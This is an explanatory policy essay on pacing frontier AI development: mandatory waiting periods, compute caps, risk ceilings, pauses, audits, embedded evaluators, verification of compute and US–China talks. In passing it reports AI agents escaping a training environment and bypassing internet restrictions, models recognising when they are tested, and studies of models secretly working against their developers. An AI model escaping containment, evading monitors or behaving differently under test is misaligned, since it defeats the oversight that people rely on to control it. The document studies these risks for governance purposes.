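A waiting period is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous. It gives people time to study a new model before they use it to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, the company can use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make future models more capable.

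Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did. If a day's research with the old model counts as one unit, 90 days with the new model produce 117 units. If the company waits 14 days before using the new model, it does 14 days of research at the old speed and 76 at the new one, which produces 112.8 units, or about 4% less. If it waits 60 days, it produces 99 units, or about 15% less.

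The share of research lost is (w/T) × (1 − 1/g), where w is the length of the wait, T is the time between models and g is the factor by which each new model speeds up research. This holds as long as w is no longer than T.

If the next model needs all 117 units, it arrives after about 93 days with a two-week wait and 104 days with a two-month wait. The two-week wait delays each model by only about three days, and the two-month wait by about two weeks.

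Lifland gets modest effects from a much more detailed model. He estimates that if a developer used a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

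Waiting periods have more effect as AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait changes little at present rates of progress, but if each new model doubled the speed of research, it would reduce research output by about 8%, and a 60-day wait would reduce it by about 33%. The rule therefore slows progress little while AI adds little to research, and slows it most when people most need extra time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

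A company could avoid waiting by releasing improvements in small steps. Ten updates that each speed up research by 3% together speed it up by 34%, even though each might be too small to count as a significantly better model. The rule should therefore count all improvements since the last model that required a wait. A company could also describe capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, from a commentator's blog, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. An evaluator could check those decisions by sampling records of which teams used the new model and what they did with it.

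### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's later plan for slowing development within one country. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Companies would then have to keep capability research below a cap, and the freed chips would go mainly to customers and safety research. In the paper's sample disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to capability research and 19% to customers.

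The cap applies from its start date and doesn't depend on a trigger. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put more durable policies in place. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of compute would roughly halve its pace under the square-root rule in Gan's model.

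Auditors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, but a cap slows harmless capability research along with dangerous research. The cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If a company learns to do the same research with half the compute, a 15% share achieves as much as 30% did before. An auditor comparing only the shares would miss this, so the disclosures should also report how much compute a standard experiment needs. Companies could also get around the cap by mislabelling compute. The proposed disclosure addresses one form of this by stating how much customer-related compute also supplies training data.

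### A ceiling on monthly risk

A developer could instead cap the chance of catastrophe in any month. A cap of 0.1% would limit the yearly risk to about 1.2%. If a new model would raise the monthly risk to 0.3%, the developer would have to improve its safeguards, limit the model's use or delay it. Unlike a fixed list of safeguards, a cap would let the developer choose the cheapest of these options.

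The 75% chance of catastrophe that Gan assumes over 18 months averages more than 7% a month, far above such a ceiling. A developer would also need a limit on the total risk over the whole period, because a risk of 0.5% a month adds up to about 9% over 18 months and 17% over three years. Slowing down without becoming any safer would therefore increase the overall danger.

Aircraft makers can work with numerical limits because they have failure rates for parts and records of millions of flights. For AI, honest forecasters might put the same monthly risk at 0.01% or 1%, and a company could hire the optimistic ones. A regulator could score forecasters on more frequent events, such as agents breaking access rules, and require the company to use a cautious estimate instead of the average. Until forecasters have a track record of this kind, a precise limit would give a false impression of accuracy.

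### A full pause

Amodei rejects a pause now, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince the company, and Mowshowitz doubts that it would notice in time. A pause with a stated trigger, such as another escape by a large group of agents, would be easier for outsiders to enforce or at least criticise.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together. According to Semafor's *View*, the pause would last a couple of years and include measures to stop countries from cheating, while existing AI would still support rapid economic growth. The column likens the proposal to a fairy tale because the plan depends on world leaders putting aside politics and greed. It is fair to question whether the plan is practical, but that criticism doesn't show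 that the pause would fail if countries agreed to it.

Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. A pause could lead to this by creating an overhang of unused progress. Suppose a company doubles its compute every six months but stops training for a year. Its next model could then use four times as much compute as its last. Without the pause, the company would have reached the same level of compute, but researchers would have had six months to study a model with twice the compute before anyone built the larger one.

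Ending a pause gradually, for example by limiting the first new model to twice the compute of the last, can avoid much of the sudden jump in capabilities that might otherwise follow. Unused progress builds up quickly if chip-making and small experiments continue during the pause. Stopping them too would reduce this build-up but make the pause harder to verify. A company could hide a large training run by dividing it among data centres or calling it product testing, but inspectors could look for the electricity use and long periods of coordinated computing that large runs need.

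### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to an October post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches. The later delays also affected training, which matters because development continues when only a release is postponed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing. Such delays may still protect the American lead, since Chinese laboratories learn from released models. ChinaTalk estimates that those laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

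| What the company held back | When | Reason given | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | August | More secure systems and further safety tests | Ended |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | Safety and security work | Apparently ended, at least in part |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November to January, or later | Better protection of weights and better alignment | Continuing |
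| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Autumn | Better filters against misuse | Continuing |

OpenAI's August pause came after it discovered that Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). The company stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

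Constantin reports that the September pause came after an agent escaped from a training environment. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September. On 30 November OpenAI described the pause in the past tense but gave no end date. By then it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least some of the work had resumed.

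Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, according to the Associated Press. Mynavi News reports that the company is moving staff, fixing security flaws, and revising its training data and tasks, and that it has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. If its safety and security work is not good enough by January, it will delay pre-training again.

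Lifland estimates that postponing pre-training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and their results can go into the January model. A 14-day wait for every new model would slow progress more. Better protection against theft is worth having even if the next model arrives almost on schedule, so the security work may matter more than the delay.

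The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. To make future delays easier to check, a developer could give evaluators its training schedule and its conditions for starting in advance. The evaluators could then compare the schedule with computing records and report whether the developer met its conditions before training began.

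## What governments can fund, require and verify

Developers choose whether to show evaluators their training schedules, and can stop when the evaluators' findings become inconvenient. Governments can make such checks compulsory. They can also fund research, tax chips, let courts award damages, or ban a model.

| Tool | Failure it corrects | Main cost | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research money | Nobody can profit from knowledge that everyone is free to use | Taxes, and competition for scarce researchers | Little, though grants may help some |
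| Compulsory risk assessments and audits | A company knows more about its models than anyone else does | Staff time, fees and delay | Heavy unless they are exempt, because much of the cost is fixed |
| Minimum safety share, or a tax on chips | A company bears only part of the harm it may cause | Less capability research, or dearer computing | Roughly in proportion to their size |
| Liability | The same, but after the harm | Insurance and lawsuits | Weak deterrence, since a firm can't pay more than it owns |
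| Power to block training or release | Some harm is too large to undo or compensate | Wrong or politically motivated refusals | Small, unless they want to reach the frontier |

### Public money for safety research

The UK spends about £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' models by agreement and has no legal power to make companies hand them over. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute.

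The United States has spent less. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. That $84 million is less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

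Government budgets for AI safety research are too small to match a company's research, so they achieve most when spent on work that companies have no reason to fund, such as tools for checking compliance with an international agreement. A government that employs experts can also judge what companies tell it. But researchers need access as well as a grant to study frontier models, and companies control that access.

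### A chip tax and liability

If companies in one country bought £200 billion of AI chips a year, a 1% tax would raise up to £2 billion, or about 30 times AISI's budget. The tax would be fairly cheap to collect because few firms sell such chips. Small developers would pay through higher prices for rented computing, but at the same rate as large ones. Hospitals and safety researchers would pay too unless they got a rebate.

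A tax is less useful for slowing capability research. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, slowing research by a quarter would require cutting its compute by about 44%, and only a very high tax would do that. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. The most optimistic developer expects the largest reward, so it may be the most willing to pay the tax and continue. A minimum safety share acts on research directly, but regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research.

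Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so that complying with an AI law would not protect a company from being sued. Liability works well when an agent deletes a customer's records, because the customer can identify the developer, prove the loss and collect the money. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but insurers might not offer new developers coverage they could afford.

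### Audits and the power to block a model

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. It proposes testing models above a set amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only because of those dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

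According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in Hot Air, his November principles extend this power to training and internal use and require testers to attack the company's protection of its weights and secret methods.

The cost of blocking models depends on how accurate the tests are. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and testers block 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. They therefore block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. If each needless block costs $1 billion, blocking is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than about $2.4 billion of harm on average. Harm on that scale is plausible from a model that could help start a pandemic, but not from one that writes insulting emails.

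Audits also need groundwork. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although they read like a list of obligations. For example, a regulator can't compare two companies' reports until expert staff have settled how both should measure the same danger.

### The law in December 2026

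| Measure | Status | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Demand documents, test models, impose fines, and order a model off the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
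| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 | Enforce transparency duties |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Nothing |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | Block training, internal use or release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Pause advanced development and dissolve companies that break the ban |

The European Union has the broadest powers in force. It has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but its separate rules for general-purpose models are in force. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also remove a model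 from the EU market, but that power doesn't let it stop training outside the EU.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both exempt a start-up with £20 million in revenue, and neither requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Amodei lists the Illinois law alongside these two as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

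No federal law does more. Axios reported that by June, President Trump had issued an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role but did not include the mandatory testing Amodei wanted. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

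### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November, according to 80,000 Hours. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but not two-thirds majorities at today's level of concern.

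Congress could still pass measures that both parties like. 80,000 Hours lists better security for model weights and stricter chip export controls as examples, and perhaps whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Congress could add money for CAISI to a defence or budget bill that a president would find hard to veto. Senators could question or reject nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath about what they are training and how much compute they are using. Hearings don't need the president's signature, so they are the quickest way to get information that companies haven't published.

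A federal law might also pre-empt, or override, state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposed federal framework, would limit pre-emption to the safety functions the federal law covers. In November, Amodei went further, saying federal rules should mostly set a minimum, with states free to demand more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his promise to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock's complaint about the company's earlier lobbying gives lawmakers a reason to wait and see which bills Anthropic supports.

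### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Auditors who see only a finished model miss much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Severe dangers can arise while a company uses a model internally, many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise tests. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

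Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The banking precedent is mixed. In 2012 the main regulator of American national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, but they did not prevent trading losses of more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had still not fixed 31 problems that its examiners had found. Bank examiners also have legal powers to see records and order changes, while Anthropic's evaluators have only the access the company grants and the right to publish.

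After its promise of 12 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, then gave six METR employees access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design, but METR may publicly explain what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removals.

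METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish freely. Those at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Six people are very few for this job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up. If each person read 100 records of agents' work a day, the team would read 3,000 a week, out of the 50 to 100 million that Anthropic's platform produces. So the team has to rely on sampling, automated searches and staff who tell them where to look.

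Another difficulty is that developers can pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and also runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that nobody should be both a company's evaluator and its business partner. Governments could remove much of this conflict of interest by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators themselves.

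OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they provide less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will choose its own priorities within that run.
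- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, is the fourth.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which warns readers without disclosing the information.

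### Why compute is easier to check than purpose

Verification means checking whether a company or country is doing what it promised. Training a frontier model takes many chips for a long time, which makes it hard to hide. If a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has and how long they have run can calculate the largest model it could have trained.

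In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what chips had been used for. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights they were training. Inspectors would examine chips at random, ask the developer for the matching training records, and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. If 1% of the chips had been used in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method works only for chips on the inspectors' list, so someone also has to track chips from the factory to the data centre.

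The purpose of research is much harder to determine. Suppose two teams each use 1,000 chips for a week of reinforcement learning, one to make a model more honest and the other to make it better at programming. Their electricity use and the traffic between their chips may look the same. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training a model from running it for customers, but telling safety research from capability research would require reading the code and data and judging the results.

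The easiest limits to verify are the least precise, since a cap on all training would also restrict useful safety research. If companies must use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, evaluators inside the company can check a sample of the labels that staff give their work, and chip records can show whether the reported total of computing power is right.

IFP wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would prototype verification tools, offer prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. The tools would be useful even without a treaty, since a domestic regulator would need many of them too.

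### The US–China dialogue

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would begin by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in November that the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said each country would be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

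Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of making sure AI "remains under human control" and that the United States kept its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

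The incident channel needs no verification, because each side decides whether to use it. The military understanding would be extremely hard to verify, since a commander could give a weapon more autonomy by changing its software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure might also come to rely on a machine's recommendations even though a person still gave the order. An agreement to limit frontier development would fall between these two in difficulty of verification, and each country would have to check several things about the other.

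| What each side would have to check | Possible evidence | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips the other has | Factory and sales records, inspections | Smuggling, or an undeclared factory |
| Whether any training run exceeds the limit | Chip records, electricity use | Splitting a run between sites |
| Whether researchers work on forbidden methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, evaluators | Small experiments in ordinary offices |
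| Whether anyone has taken restricted models abroad | Security audits | Copying the weights |

The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. IFP recommends using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare for verification. The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better, although its Plan A put international coordination first. A country that already inspects its own companies would have tools and experience to bring to the negotiations.

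### What surveys of the public and researchers support

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, August–October 2024 | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough: 58% of adults, 56% of experts |
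| Grace and colleagues, on safety | Some of 2,778 published AI researchers, October 2023 | Should society give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now? | 70% more |
| Grace and colleagues, on speed | Some of the same researchers | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic about humanity's future? | 35% slower, 27% the current pace, 38% faster |

80,000 Hours also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly, but it doesn't give the poll's wording or date.

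These results are good evidence that most Americans don't want the government to drop safety rules to speed up AI development, but they don't show how much people would give up to keep those rules. Gallup asked about slower development without specifying its consequences, and some respondents might answer differently if it meant waiting another two years for a cancer drug. AI was also not among the three biggest issues in the November election, according to 80,000 Hours. The surveys therefore can't justify a particular policy, such as a 60-day wait or a 25% safety share.

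In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers supported safety funding far more than slowing down. But only about 15% of those contacted replied, and respondents who wanted a faster pace may have changed their minds after the Hugging Face attack. A new survey with the same questions would be very useful.

### The case against regulation

Trump's main argument is that the United States must stay ahead. Alberto reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins", and in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" while admitting that AI has some bad elements that people need to watch. The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule would slow American companies and how large their lead is. It is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone than against a rule on protecting model weights, which would make it harder for China to catch up by theft.

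Some opponents of binding rules think the government knows too little to write good ones. Amodei takes this seriously, and says it is why Anthropic earlier asked only for transparency, when laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks models have made the dangers clear enough for binding rules. Opponents can reply that the next danger may again be one that no rule covers. That is a good reason to require general risk assessments and to review any list of mandatory tests often.

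Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, would rely on existing liability law and new transparency duties. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, while people learn more about the technology. Developers would face fewer conflicting state rules, which would help small firms most because they have the fewest lawyers. But IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of AI research by 2028, so states might still be barred from passing those laws when they most needed them.

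Others distrust the people who would regulate AI. Hot Air argues that outside auditors would come from a network of organisations that Anthropic and its associates fund or control. Its evidence doesn't establish control, but the worry about conflicts of interest is fair, as Accenture's two roles show. Freedom Bunker reports that the start-up founder Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding, letting companies appeal to a court, and limiting the grounds for blocking a model.

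IFP also wants to avoid powers that officials could easily misuse or that would disadvantage careful companies. It prefers measures that cost little if the feared dangers never appear, such as better testing and stronger defences against cyberattack. It warns that an unprepared government may react to a serious incident with a much cruder measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.
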